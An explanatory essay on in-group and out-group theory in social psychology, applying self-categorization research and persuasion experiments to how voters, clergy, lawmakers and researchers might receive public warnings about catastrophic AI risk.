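# Who counts as in-group when different audiences hear a warning about AI

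## What does it mean for a messenger to be in-group, and why would it matter for an AI warning?

An *in-group* is a group that a person sees themselves as belonging to at a given moment, and an *out-group* is one they see as "them". The psychologists Henri Tajfel and John Turner built a body of theory on this distinction in the 1970s and 1980s. It centres on *social identity*, the part of a person's self-image that comes from belonging to a group such as a party, church, trade or nation. Group membership matters for persuasion because people tend to listen differently to members of their own group. It matters for AI warnings (public claims that advanced AI could cause catastrophe, up to human extinction or loss of human control) because many of the most prominent ones come from people who work in AI, and most of the people who hear them do not.

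### One warning and four listeners

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at its rival OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of text. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The post drew 24.1 million views, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026).

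Suppose that four of those viewers are a machine-learning researcher at another company, a Republican voter in Ohio, a Baptist pastor in Georgia and a member of the British parliament. (These four are fictions. How real voters, pastors and lawmakers react is a matter for evidence.)

The researcher knows what pretraining involves and has probably sat in the same conference halls as Coxon. When Coxon writes about the people building AI, he is writing about her. She may think he is badly wrong, but she will see him as a mistaken colleague and want to know what he saw. The voter used to work in a tyre plant, and to him "the people building AI" means some very well-paid young people on the coast. The pastor has preached on the end of the world more than once, so the subject doesn't put him off, but he doesn't share the two employers or the technical speciality on which Coxon rests his case. The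 member of parliament has a small majority and a party whip. She would see a backbencher from her own party as being on her side, but Coxon is a former employee of American companies.

So Coxon is an insider to only one of the four, and even that depends on who each listener thinks the *messenger* is, meaning the person or body they take the warning to come from, whoever wrote it. Coxon's thread soon filled the headlines and cable news. If the voter heard about it from a host he watches every evening and took it as the host's own alarm, the host is the messenger for him.

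The credentials that make someone an insider in the AI field can make them more of an outsider to other audiences. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), an account of the September warnings, stresses that they came from people who do the work themselves, not from outside critics. One of them is Evan Hubinger, who leads the Anthropic team that stress-tests the company's safety methods, and who did not resign. He put the risk that AI kills all humans within a decade above ten per cent. A voter could accept all of this and still see Hubinger as one of "them". Coxon seems to have anticipated this problem, because he added that his warning was not a marketing stunt. That line makes most sense as a reply to people who already see AI companies as "them" and are ready to dismiss a warning from the staff as a way to promote the product.

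Some researchers also see themselves as separate from the public. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) describes an interview with Tao Lin, who works on safeguards at Anthropic. Lin expected AI to make nearly everyone permanently unemployable and thought people should be angry with him, but he did not expect to face their anger: "We live in a bubble. I won't meet those people."

Coxon can't count on every AI researcher to see a fellow in-group member either. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) describes an October 2026 meeting, organised by the safety nonprofit FAR.AI, where academic AI researchers formed their own group. Some of the discussion was about stopping a future AI from sending space probes across the universe. The academics disliked such speculation, which the essay traces to the "AI winters", periods when the field's reputation suffered because it had overpromised.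 An academic who thinks of herself at that moment as a careful scientist among enthusiasts may see Coxon as one of the enthusiasts, even though they both train neural networks.

### Expert, trusted, liked and alike

Being in-group is different from being an expert, or from being trusted, liked or similar in appearance. Suppose the pastor has a heart condition. His cardiologist is an expert, he likes her and trusts her with his life, and they look enough alike to be siblings. But she is a lapsed Catholic, and if she told him that his church was wrong about baptism, he would smile and change the subject. A deacon from a Baptist church in Lagos looks nothing like the pastor and has no medical training, and the two once quarrelled so badly over money that the pastor would not trust him with the collection. Yet on baptism, the pastor sees the deacon as one of "us" and the cardiologist as an outsider.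 He may still reject what the deacon says, but he will feel that he has to answer it.

People tend to like and trust members of their own groups, and often look like them, which makes it hard to tell from the evidence whether an audience sees a messenger as in-group. A poll that asks whom people trust on AI measures only trust, and a respondent may trust a computer scientist the way a pastor trusts his cardiologist, without seeing him as one of his own. High survey ratings for AI scientists would therefore not show that the public counts them as in-group. It would also be a mistake to infer trust from group membership, since many voters regard a politician as one of their own but wouldn't believe what he says.

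Group membership has particular room to influence how people judge a warning about AI because so few of them can check the claim. A voter can't inspect a frontier model, but he does have *source cues*, information about who is speaking rather than what is said. He can use these cues to judge whether the speaker knows the subject, whose side the speaker is on, and who would lose out if everybody acted on the warning. Expertise settles only the first question, and a voter who suspects that a slowdown, or a race, would come at the expense of people like him has reason to care about the other two.

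Research on minority influence, the process by which a few dissenters bring a majority round, gives the main reason to expect a messenger's group membership to matter. Serge Moscovici argued in the 1970s that people often go along with a majority in public without thinking much about the issue, whereas a consistent minority makes them examine the arguments, and some then change their minds in private. Later experimenters varied whether the dissenters belonged to the participants' own group, and participants tended to consider in-group dissenters' views more fully. One explanation is that people expect outsiders to disagree, so they are more likely to take dissent from an insider as a sign that their own side may have missed something. They may still not agree, though, and insiders can be penalized for speaking up. In a 1951 experiment, Stanley Schachter placed an accomplice in each of several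 discussion groups and told him to disagree with everyone throughout. The members talked to him more and more, and the more cohesive groups ended by rejecting him.

### Who warns, and how many researchers are alarmed

Much of the alarm comes from researchers. Within two days of Coxon's post, others had backed him, including Paul Christiano, a prominent AI alignment researcher. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Christiano as seeing "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Two months earlier, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories warned of a real risk that AI development could outrun people's ability to understand or control the results, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools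 for slowing it down.

Company heads also warn about AI. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10 to 25 per cent. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a campaigners' text that argues for halting the race, lists this figure with similar remarks by Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. Public bodies and their advisers have raised concerns too. In September 2026 a European expert council that included the economist Philippe Aghion, the former EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio listed resilience to AI crises among its five urgent objectives. To the member of parliament, Vestager, unlike Coxon, is a fellow politician. Lawmakers have brought bills, and some clergy speak about AI, though more often about work and human dignity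 than about extinction.

How far the alarmed researchers represent their field depends heavily on the question asked. The newest figure is from November 2026, when Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. The worried are no longer a minority on that question, at least among those who answered. But the question was about policy, and someone can want a slower pace because of cyberattacks or lost jobs and still think extinction very unlikely.

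The most recent source for probabilities is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which reports a May and June 2026 survey of its standing expert panel. The panel estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI will directly cause a catastrophe in which more than a tenth of the people alive die within five years. The median expert put it at 10% if AI progress up to 2030 is rapid and 2% if it is slow. The institute defines rapid progress as AI that can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks.

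A Delphi study, in which experts answer in repeated rounds, produced more alarming estimates, but it set a much lower threshold for catastrophe. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), who answered in late 2025, judged that 18 of 24 listed risks each had a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years if nothing changed. The study counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths or, even without any deaths, more than 100 billion dollars in losses.

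The best evidence that the alarmed are unusual comes from a University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). The team suspected that a few powerful voices dominated the public debate and might not represent the field. They asked an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and sorted the answers by hand. Only 3% named an existential threat, according to the team's summary, RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. Tech Brew (2025) reported that 54% in the same survey saw more benefits than risks and 9% the opposite, with the caveat that the answers date from the summer of 2024, before reasoning models.

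The 3% and the Forecasting Research Institute's 10% can both be right. The 3% includes only people whose chief concern is extinction, and far more people consider it a real possibility. A researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in ten may still worry most about disinformation, which is already happening.

Most discussion of the subject still relies on a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The median answer to its question about human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) restates. Of the respondents, 38% gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. As late as November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at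 10%* (2026) compared the answers of 241 AI models with those of the survey's respondents. The survey is now dated, because its respondents had not seen AI agents do a day's skilled work, but it shows that alarm was widespread in the field well before the warnings of 2026.

Somewhere between a third and a half of AI researchers seem to think there is at least a 10 per cent chance of some very large disaster. Definitions and samples differ too much to give a narrower range, and the choice of sample matters a great deal. The organisers of a public event on the subject at Harvard asked their audience a slightly reworded version of the 2023 question, and the median answer before the event was in the 40 to 60 per cent band. These people had chosen to attend an event about extinction, so they were not a representative sample.

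The machine-learning researcher among the four listeners can see from these numbers that Coxon is not a lone eccentric, because a large part of her own profession shares at least some of his fear. The voter may be impressed by the number of experts, but that does not make any of them members of his in-group.

### In-group to whom, and when

The same listener can also draw the line between in-group and out-group differently depending on the subject. A Republican in Ohio and a software engineer in San Francisco are fellow Americans when the subject is China, but are less likely to see each other that way when the subject is California. Psychologists call the degree to which an identity is active in a situation its *salience*, and it already matters in AI policy. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes the US Treasury's reply when AI leaders asked for restraint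 in September 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause". The "we" here is a nation competing with China. To a listener who accepts that framing, a researcher calling for a slowdown may sound as if he is arguing China's case, whatever his nationality.

In-group status is a relation between a speaker and an audience at a given moment, so whether an AI researcher is in-group depends on the listener and the occasion. The practical question is which messengers are in-group for the audiences with a say over AI: voters of both American parties, religious congregations, and lawmakers and their staff. A harder question is how much in-group status changes their response to a warning. Psychologists have run many experiments on group identity and persuasion, but few of them are about AI. The evidence on AI is mostly surveys, focus groups and reports from professional campaigners.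 These record whom people say they would listen to, but people may end up believing someone else.

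## What decides which group identity is active when a warning is heard?

The Ohio voter is a Republican, a former tyre worker, an American and a human being, and he could listen to Coxon's warning as any one of these. In *Rediscovering the Social Group* (1987), the founding statement of *self-categorization theory*, John Turner and four colleagues tried to explain how people move between such identities. Penelope Oakes argued in its chapter on salience that an identity becomes active when a person is ready to use it (*accessibility*) and it matches the differences he sees among the people in front of him (*fit*).

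### Person, group and human being

Turner and colleagues described three levels at which people can think of themselves. Hornsey (2008) calls them personal, social and human identity in *Social Identity Theory and Self-categorization Theory*. The voter's personal identity includes what sets him apart from his friends, such as his temper and his bad knee. His social identity might be as a Republican rather than a Democrat, or as a man who worked with his hands rather than one who didn't. His human identity is as a person rather than an animal. The theorists allowed for any number of levels in between, so the pastor can identify as a Southern Baptist, a Baptist, a Protestant or a Christian, depending on the company.

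In the original version, as one of these levels becomes more salient, the others become less so. Hornsey notes that some later researchers found this too rigid, since people often combine identities. A churchgoing software engineer may well hear a warning about AI as both a Christian and an engineer.

When a group identity is salient, people start to see themselves as examples of the group, more or less interchangeable with its other members. Turner called this depersonalization. A Republican voter, for example, asks what people like him think of something instead of what he thinks of it himself. According to the theory, this is why insiders' dissent carries weight, since people expect to agree with those they see as the same kind of person as themselves. If a fellow Republican tells the voter that AI might kill everybody, the voter can move towards that view or decide that the man isn't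 much of a Republican. Dropping him from the group is often easier, as it was for Schachter's discussion groups.

Shared opinions matter more when people meet as individuals. Milton Rokeach claimed in 1960 that people dislike outsiders mainly because they assume that outsiders believe different things. In several experiments, white participants did say that they preferred a Black person who shared their beliefs to a white person who didn't. In his textbook *Prejudice*, Brown objects that these participants judged one individual after another, each of whom happened to belong to a group.

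In 1973 Michael Billig and Henri Tajfel tested whether people favour others for sharing their tastes or for belonging to the same group. They asked participants to divide rewards between other people. Some participants were told that they shared a taste in paintings with certain recipients, some that a coin toss had put them in the same group as certain recipients, some both, and some neither. On a scale from −12 to +12, where a positive score means favouring one's own side, the score was 1.0 for shared taste alone, 2.0 for the coin toss alone, 3.9 for both and −0.2 for neither. Only the two scores that involved a group differed reliably from zero. So a voter who met Coxon on a train might warm to him because they have the same fears, but might care much less about those fears once the voter had sorted the people in the argument into sides.

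### Accessibility: the identity a person reaches for

Oakes took the idea of accessibility from the psychologist Jerome Bruner, who argued in 1957 that the more easily a category comes to mind, the less evidence a person needs before using it. An identity can come to mind easily because of long habit, because the person cares about it, or because something has just brought it up.

A group category can be active out of habit or because something in the situation prompts it, and a 1975 experiment separates the two. Quanty and colleagues asked people to sort photographs of faces into Jewish and non-Jewish, and worked out how much evidence each person needed before saying "Jewish", with a higher figure meaning more evidence. Brown reports that the less prejudiced participants had a threshold of 0.39 with no reward, −0.01 when paid for spotting Jewish faces, and 0.39 when paid for spotting non-Jewish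 ones. The more prejudiced participants were so used to the category that the money made little difference, and their thresholds were 0.05, 0.05 and 0.03 in the same three conditions.

Party identity may work the same way for strong partisans, who apply it to any subject. A voter with looser attachments might behave more like Quanty's less prejudiced group and listen as a parent, a worker or an American, depending on which identity was recently brought to mind. This is an analogy, because participants in the experiment were sorting other people by their faces, not themselves.

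### Comparative fit, with five invented people

Accessibility alone would leave the voter stuck with his favourite identity all day. Fit is what ties identity to the situation, and one part of it, *comparative fit*, comes with a formula. Turner and colleagues proposed that people treat a set of individuals as a group to the extent that the members differ less from each other than they do from everyone else in view. They put this as the *meta-contrast ratio*:

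$$\text{meta-contrast ratio} = \frac{\text{average difference between members and everyone else}}{\text{average difference among members}}$$

This example involves a listener (L), his neighbour (N), a researcher warning about AI (R), an AI executive (E) and an AI industry lobbyist (B). The scores below are invented and run from 1 to 7.

| Person | Worry about AI | Closeness to the tech industry |
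|---|---|---|
| L, listener | 5 | 2 |
| N, neighbour | 6 | 1 |
| R, warning researcher | 6 | 6 |
| E, AI executive | 2 | 7 |
| B, lobbyist | 1 | 6 |

Suppose first that the conversation is about how worried people are. In the group L+N+R, L differs from the two outsiders by 3 and 4, and N and R each differ from them by 4 and 5, so the average difference is 4.17. Within the group, L differs by 1 from both N and R, who don't differ from each other, so the average is 0.67. The ratio of the first average to the second is 6.25. Without the researcher, the members of L+N differ from outsiders by 1, 3, 4, 0, 4 and 5, an average of 2.83, and from each other by 1, so the ratio is 2.83. L+N+R, which includes the researcher, has the highest ratio of any group that contains L.

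Now let the conversation turn to who is close to the tech industry.

| Subject | Group | Average difference from outsiders | Average difference among members | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worry | L+N+R | 25/6 = 4.17 | 2/3 = 0.67 | 6.25 |
| Worry | L+N | 17/6 = 2.83 | 1 | 2.83 |
| Closeness | L+N+R | 21/6 = 3.50 | 10/3 = 3.33 | 1.05 |
| Closeness | L+N | 29/6 = 4.83 | 1 | 4.83 |

When the subject is closeness to industry, the researcher differs from L by 4 and from N by 5, but from the executive by only 1. A group that includes him is barely coherent, and L and N fit together better without him. The researcher is therefore in L's group when they talk about worry and outside it when they talk about industry, though nobody's views or positions have changed.

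The ratio is undefined for N and R as a pair, because their worry scores are identical and the denominator is zero. The five people being compared are also fixed in advance, and the result depends heavily on who they are. If the listener had only his neighbour and the researcher in mind, there would be no executive or lobbyist to make the three of them look alike.

### Normative fit: behaving as the group is supposed to

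A ratio doesn't capture what the differences mean. Six people might divide into three tall and three short without anyone seeing the tall ones as a faction. Oakes therefore added *normative fit*, which requires the differences to also match what the person expects of those groups.

Oakes, Turner and Haslam tested both kinds of fit in 1991. In their first experiment, participants watched a tape-and-slide presentation in which six people discussed an issue on which men and women might be expected to differ. The group had either three men and three women or one man and five women, and it split either three against three or one against five. In some versions, all the men disagreed with all the women. In others, the split cut across sex. Participants then rated the same man on masculine and feminine traits and explained why he had said what he said. They put most weight on his being a man when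 three men disagreed with three women.

That result goes against a rival 1978 proposal by Shelley Taylor, Susan Fiske and others that a category comes to mind when someone stands out. By that reasoning, people should have seen a man most strongly as a man when he was the only one in the room.

In the second experiment, the speakers were three arts students and three science students, who discussed university life. The researchers also varied whether an arts student's views were those people expect of arts students. Participants stereotyped the speakers most, and were most inclined to attribute what they said to their faculty, when the arts students disagreed with the science students and the arts student also expressed the expected views.

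Three years later, van Knippenberg, van Twuyver and Pepels studied how the topic of a conversation affects the way viewers group the speakers. Their discussion included male and female students and male and female teachers, so viewers could divide the same people by sex or by whether they were students or teachers. Afterwards, viewers had to remember who had said what. If they confused one woman with another more often than with a man, they were grouping the speakers by sex. Viewers confused speakers of the same sex more often when positions on positive discrimination for women followed sex. More generally, viewers used whichever division matched the positions people took.

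A warning about AI layoffs may lead a listener to divide the world into workers and bosses, and a warning about a race with Beijing may lead him to divide it into Americans and Chinese. If a voter expects tech people to promote their products, a researcher who says the product is dangerous has poor normative fit as a tech person, so the voter can more easily see him as something else. But a voter who suspects that alarm is itself a form of promotion, a suspicion Coxon tried to head off, would find that the warning fits his picture of the industry.

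### The most typical member

Groups have better and worse examples, and the theory gives most influence to the best ones. Turner and colleagues used the same ratio for individuals: divide a person's average difference from outsiders by his average difference from fellow members. On worry, the researcher R differs from the executive and the lobbyist by 4.5 on average and from L and N by 0.5, which gives him a score of 9. The listener himself scores only 3.5. While worry is the subject, then, the researcher is a more typical member of the listener's group than the listener is, and L should drift towards R's view. (The neighbour also scores 9, and he lives next door.)

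Who counts as typical of a group also depends on what the group is compared with. Oakes, in the *Blackwell Handbook of Social Psychology*, describes an experiment in which students at the Australian National University read about six students from a Catholic university, whose students people generally thought of as conservative. Some of the information portrayed students in the group as progressive, frivolous and rebellious. It changed the readers' picture of Catholic students more when it was spread across all six than when it was concentrated in three, which is the usual result, because three thorough rebels look like exceptions. But the result reversed for the half of the readers who also expected to read about the Call to Australia Party, a fundamentalist right-wing group. Compared with the party, Catholic students as a whole looked fairly progressive, so the three rebels seemed typical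 enough to change the readers' picture of the group.

Comparison can also make an out-group's extremists seem more representative of it. In a 1995 experiment by Haslam, McGarty and colleagues, participants who disliked authority watched four people, one extreme and one moderate, agree that the law should be tougher. The more the researchers reminded participants of their own position, the more representative of the four the extreme speaker seemed compared with the moderate. Similarly, a voter who sees the whole AI field as "them" might take its most startling member as representative, whether that person predicts extinction or looks forward to replacing the human race.

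### Changing the comparison

If fit depends on who else is in view, then adding another group should change how people see the groups already there. Haslam, Turner and colleagues tested this during the Gulf War of 1990–91 by asking Australian students to choose, from a list, the traits they thought described Americans. One group of students did this with Australia and Britain as the other countries in the exercise, a second group also had the Soviet Union, and a third had both the Soviet Union and Iraq. The researchers ran the study at the start of the war and again at the end. Most of the students opposed the war, and among those who had only Australia and Britain for comparison, the image of Americans was worse at the end than at the start. Students whose comparison included Iraq chose more negative traits for Americans even at the start.

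The category "AI researcher" is probably no more fixed than "American". The same researcher may look like an independent scientist next to a lobbyist and like a rich young man from a tech company next to a nurse.

A comparison can also change how people see their own group. In *Social categorization and group homogeneity*, Haslam, Oakes and colleagues (1995) asked Australians to judge how widely various traits applied to Australians and to Americans. Participants saw more variety among Australians when they judged them alone than when they judged them alongside Americans. A second experiment, with 297 participants, confirmed this effect and showed that how flattering the traits were also mattered. People have a stake in how their own group looks, which a ratio of differences doesn't take into account.

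### An injured man in the wrong shirt

The experiments described so far measured judgments on paper, but *Identity and Emergency Intervention* (Levine, Prosser and colleagues, 2005) measured what people do. The researchers recruited 45 male students at Lancaster University who supported Manchester United and didn't know they had been chosen for that reason. Each student filled in questionnaires about supporting United, then set off for another building to watch a video about football crowds. On the way, a jogger working for the researchers slipped on a grass bank, clutched his ankle and shouted in pain. He wore a United shirt, a shirt of their rivals Liverpool, or a plain sports shirt. Three hidden observers recorded whether the student stopped to ask or help.

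In a second study, 32 United supporters followed the same procedure, but the questionnaires asked what they shared with other football fans. The researchers also told them that most research focuses on hooligans, and that this study was about the good side of being a fan.

| Identity that the questionnaires raised | United shirt | Plain shirt | Liverpool shirt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manchester United supporter | 12 of 13 helped | 4 of 12 | 3 of 10 |
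| Football fan | 8 of 10 | 2 of 9 | 7 of 10 |

(The figures leave out 13 students who never noticed the accident.)

The share of participants who helped the Liverpool supporter rose from three in ten to seven in ten after a few minutes of paperwork about football in general. The man in the plain shirt got no more help, because the wider identity of football fan still excluded him.

The numbers are small, and all the participants were young men at one university. The observers could see which shirt the jogger was wearing. The two identities were also tested in separate studies, so students were not randomly assigned to think of themselves as United supporters or as football fans. The second group reported a weaker attachment to United, about 3.9 on a five-point scale against 4.5 in the first. Levine and colleagues attribute this to timing, because the second group answered that question after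 thinking about fans in general and learning that the accident was staged. Stopping to ask a jogger about his ankle is also a much smaller step than accepting that AI may be about to kill everyone, so the effect of group identity on persuasion needs to be tested separately.

### Can anyone work out fit in advance?

The main objection is that fit is much easier to identify afterwards than to predict. Hornsey reports the broadest version of this complaint, that the theory has become so flexible that almost any result can be read as support for it.

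For the five invented people, the formula gives a clear answer on worry alone and on closeness to industry alone, but a real listener will have both in mind. If L gives them equal weight and adds up the differences, the group with the researcher scores 1.92 and the group without him scores 3.83, so he is out. For him to be in, worry would have to count nearly four times as much as closeness. Nobody can tell beforehand how a voter will weigh the two, so anyone can pick a weight afterwards that gives the right answer.

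The Gulf War study has a similar problem. Adding Iraq made Americans look worse to Australians, though someone working from comparison alone might have predicted the opposite, since Iraq would make the two seem more alike. Perhaps the word "Iraq" made the students think of a war they disliked. That explanation is sensible, but it is easier to think of after seeing the results.

The similarities people see can depend on what they believe. Oakes describes a study by Medin and Wattenmaker in which people looked at two sets of children's drawings and explained how they differed. All the faces in one set were smiling. People took this as a sign of health when they believed mentally healthy children had drawn the set, and as a sign that the children couldn't vary an expression when they believed the children were uncreative.

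Oakes sees this dependence on context as the point of the theory, not a weakness. Tears mean something different at a wedding than at a funeral, and someone who classified people the same way in every setting would misjudge them. She says the theory predicts that a division into "us" and "them" will become active when it matches differences between people in a way that makes sense given the perceiver's motives and background beliefs. Experimenters can test this by fixing the people, the topic and the expectations, as the 1991 experiments did.

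*On the context dependence of national stereotypes* (1997) reports a later test of a more specific prediction. The researchers expected people's picture of the Scots to change depending on which nation the Scots were compared with, but only on traits that help distinguish them from that nation. The data supported this prediction.

The reply is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out the rival accounts. The debate over people who stand out continued into the 1990s, when Oakes argued that an experiment by Monica Biernat and Theresa Vescio fit her account better than Taylor and Fiske's. In *Still another look at the effects of fit and novelty*, Biernat and Vescio conceded that their memory data fit her account, but said the data weren't enough to decide between the two accounts. They still found that people judged a Black person more extremely when he or she was the only Black person in the group,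 as Taylor and Fiske would expect.

There is also evidence that a cue can bring a category to mind almost automatically. In 1996 Irene Blair and Mahzarin Banaji flashed words such as "gentle" or "mechanic" for 150 milliseconds, and people were then quicker to identify a name as male or female when it matched the stereotype. That seems too little time to weigh up who differs from whom. If "works at an AI company" is such a cue, the voter may have classed Coxon as one of "them" before reaching the end of the sentence. Oakes doubts that such results tell us much about real situations, where people have goals and something at stake, but the evidence she describes doesn't settle the question.

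For a real audience, the theory is more useful for identifying what might move a messenger in or out of the group than for predicting whether he will move. Who else is in view, the topic and the identity the listener usually uses all seem to matter, and a speaker can affect some of them. But no one gives the Ohio voter a questionnaire before he watches the news, and the host chooses who appears beside the researcher.

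## Does changing the active identity change whom people listen to?

Suppose a questionnaire gets the Ohio voter thinking about his daughter for five minutes before he answers questions about AI. He might give a more worried answer than if he had been thinking of himself as a Republican, because he is asking himself what a father ought to think. That is a change of opinion, which can happen without a speaker. Or he might change whom he believes, and listen to someone he would otherwise have ignored, such as a children's doctor who warns about AI.

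Only a change in whom people listen to matters for choosing who should deliver a warning, and it is harder to test than a change in opinion. To test for a change in opinion, an experimenter needs a *prime*, which is a task or cue that brings an identity to mind, and a question about the issue. To test for a change in whom people listen to, the experimenter also needs at least two messengers who use the same words, and must show that the prime helps one more than the other. Political experiments mostly test only for a change in opinion. The relevant laboratory studies of whom people listen to come largely from Turner and his colleagues, and several used groups the participants already belonged to, without any prime.

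### An outsider can push people the wrong way

Moscovici's followers thought that a dissenting minority changes people's private opinions because it is different from them, while Turner's side thought that lasting influence comes from people the listener sees as similar. David and Turner (1996), in *Studies in Self-Categorization and Minority Conversion*, tested both views in two experiments. Participants were given an opinion from a majority or a minority, either in their own group or in an opposing one. The groups were real and mattered to the participants, and the opinions concerned the issue that divided the groups.

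Both experiments aimed to distinguish real changes of mind from outward agreement. The first measured attitudes immediately and again after a delay, and the second measured them in public and in private.

Participants moved away from out-group messengers, towards a more extreme version of their own group's position, and they were just as extreme later and in private. This happened whether the out-group messengers were a majority or a minority. Moscovici's pattern, in which majorities get more surface agreement and minorities get more lasting agreement, appeared only with in-group messengers, and even there the difference was one of degree.

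If this carries over to AI, a voter who sees tech people as an out-group could come away from Coxon's thread less worried about AI than if he had never read it. But the participants already had a side on the issue, and their groups had a position they could fall back on. Many voters have no side on AI extinction yet, so an outsider's warning may simply have no effect on them.

### How a disliked radical becomes "one of us"

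The 1996 experiments kept the boundary between the groups fixed. In a follow-up under the same main title, David and Turner (1999) shifted it by having participants consider their own group either alone or alongside an opposing one. The messenger was always a minority within the participants' own group, and that minority had more influence when participants also considered the opposing group.

Comparative fit explains this. The careful academic sees Coxon as one of the enthusiasts. At a meeting with only him and her colleagues, the biggest disagreement is between Coxon, the radical, and everyone else, so she can show that she belongs with the careful people by keeping her distance from him. If a lobbyist joins the panel and says that all worry about AI is a hoax, the biggest disagreement is between the lobbyist and everyone else. The academic and Coxon both think that AI can go badly wrong,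 which hardly seemed worth mentioning before the lobbyist spoke. She may still think Coxon exaggerates, but he is now on her side of the argument, and she has a reason to find out whether he is right.

The same tactic can backfire with other listeners. It gives anyone who identifies with the lobbyist's side a clearer out-group to move away from, and the 1996 results suggest they would do so. A televised debate between an alarmed researcher and a company spokesman might therefore win over the mildly worried but harden the views of people who like the company.

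The alarmed researchers may also not be the kind of minority these experiments studied. Wood, Pool and colleagues (1996), in *Self definition defensive processing and influence*, point out that experimenters usually define a minority as a small number of people with an unpopular view. Definitions often add that the minority has no special competence or status, to distinguish it from experts and political leaders who hold unusual opinions. Bengio and Hubinger have a great deal of competence and status. Wood and other colleagues' synthesis of 97 minority-influence experiments therefore provides little evidence about what happens when the dissenters are some of the best-known people in their field.

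Wood and colleagues themselves found that participants moved towards a majority's view, or away from that of a minority they disliked, when they judged the group relevant to how they saw themselves. They used no prime, so the people who cared about a group may have differed from the others in further ways. Still, like the other results, this suggests that a messenger whose group the listener never thinks about gets neither the benefit of being in-group nor the penalty of being out-group.

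### The group has to have something to do with the subject

If an in-group messenger has an advantage, it should grow when the group is salient. *The effects of salient group memberships on persuasion* by McGarty, Haslam and colleagues (1994) examines this prediction. Other researchers asked how the advantage works and when it disappears.

In 1990 Diane Mackie, Leila Worth and Arlene Asuncion had students read either strong or weak arguments from a member of their own group or another group. When the issue mattered to the group, strong arguments from an insider persuaded students more than weak ones did, so they were evidently paying attention to the content. Neither kind persuaded them when it came from an outsider. When the issue had nothing to do with the group, they accepted the insider's message whether the arguments were strong or weak.

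Twenty years later, Wyer (2010), in *Selective self-categorization*, found a different result for irrelevant groups. In-group messengers were more persuasive than out-group messengers when the group's defining trait was relevant to the issue, and equally persuasive when it wasn't.

The two studies disagree about whether being an insider helps a speaker on a subject unrelated to the group, but they agree that relevance changes how people listen. Wyer's result is the less encouraging one for anyone who hopes to match messengers to audiences. The pastor may see the Baptist deacon from Lagos as an insider on baptism, but being a Baptist may not help the deacon on whether an AI system could escape human control. He would first have to make AI a question for Baptists, perhaps by talking about what people owe to God's creation. The machine-learning researcher doesn't have this problem with her colleagues,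 because her warning is about the field they share.

### Parents, Democrats and Australian conservatives

For her 2013 experiment, *The Influence of Competing Identity Primes on Political Preferences*, Samara Klar recruited people who were both parents and Democrats. She chose issues on which the two identities conflict, then reminded participants of one or both. Their political preferences depended on which identity she brought to mind. When she brought up both, the outcome depended on how forcefully she appealed to each.

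That last case is closest to ordinary life. An advertisement may address the Ohio voter as a father, and the next news item may address him as a Republican. A campaigner who gets him to think about his daughter can't assume he will still be thinking about her when Coxon's name comes up.

*It's political* (Unsworth and Fielding, 2014) tested how thinking about their political party affects Australians' answers to questions about climate change. The Labor government had put a price on carbon, and the opposition, a coalition of the Liberal and National parties, had promised to scrap it. In the first experiment, with 126 university students, the researchers told the primed group that the study would compare supporters of the two sides, and asked for three words to describe each. These students then chose a side and read a paragraph about what each party said on climate. The control group did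 none of this. Both groups then estimated what percentage of climate change is due to humans.

Right-wing students gave a much lower estimate in the primed group than in the control group, 40.5% against 64.4%. The article prints these figures the other way round, and does the same in its second experiment, but this is probably a mistake, because its abstract, discussion and policy results all indicate that the prime lowered belief. Left-wing students answered much the same with or without the prime.

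The second experiment repeated the procedure with a national panel whose average age was 51, and Unsworth and Fielding analysed the answers of 646 people. The estimate among right-wing participants was 36.0% with the prime and 44.7% without it. Primed right-wing participants were also more likely to say the government was doing too much about climate change. Their support for a carbon price was slightly lower, but the difference was too small to be reliable on its own. The estimate among left-wing participants again differed little, at 67.0% with the prime and 64.7% without it.

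The gap was 24 points among students and 9 points among the wider public. Based on the published test statistics, the shift among right-wingers was roughly 0.9 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.35 in the second, if the primed and control groups were about equal in size. The second figure is the better estimate for the general public.

Unsworth and Fielding suggest that the left did not shift because of the political situation at the time. Labor was in power, had already set itself apart with its carbon price, and had toned down its language on climate, so its supporters had no clear direction to move in. Right-wing voters, however, had a government to oppose. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and they call for a test in another country.

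### Was it the identity or the party line?

A larger problem with the second experiment is that the researchers removed anyone who didn't write three words for each party. They could only do this in the primed group, because the control group wasn't asked to write any. Together with the removal of some careless respondents, this cut the primed group from 401 people to 315, but the control group only from 335 to 331. People who can't think of three words for each party probably don't follow politics much, so removing them from only the primed group leaves that group more partisan. This alone could make its right-wing answers look more extreme, even if the prime did nothing.

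The prime also differed from the control condition in two ways. It made people think of themselves as party supporters, and it gave them their party's position on climate change. A right-wing voter who had never paid attention to the coalition's climate policy may simply have learned it from the paragraph and adopted it.

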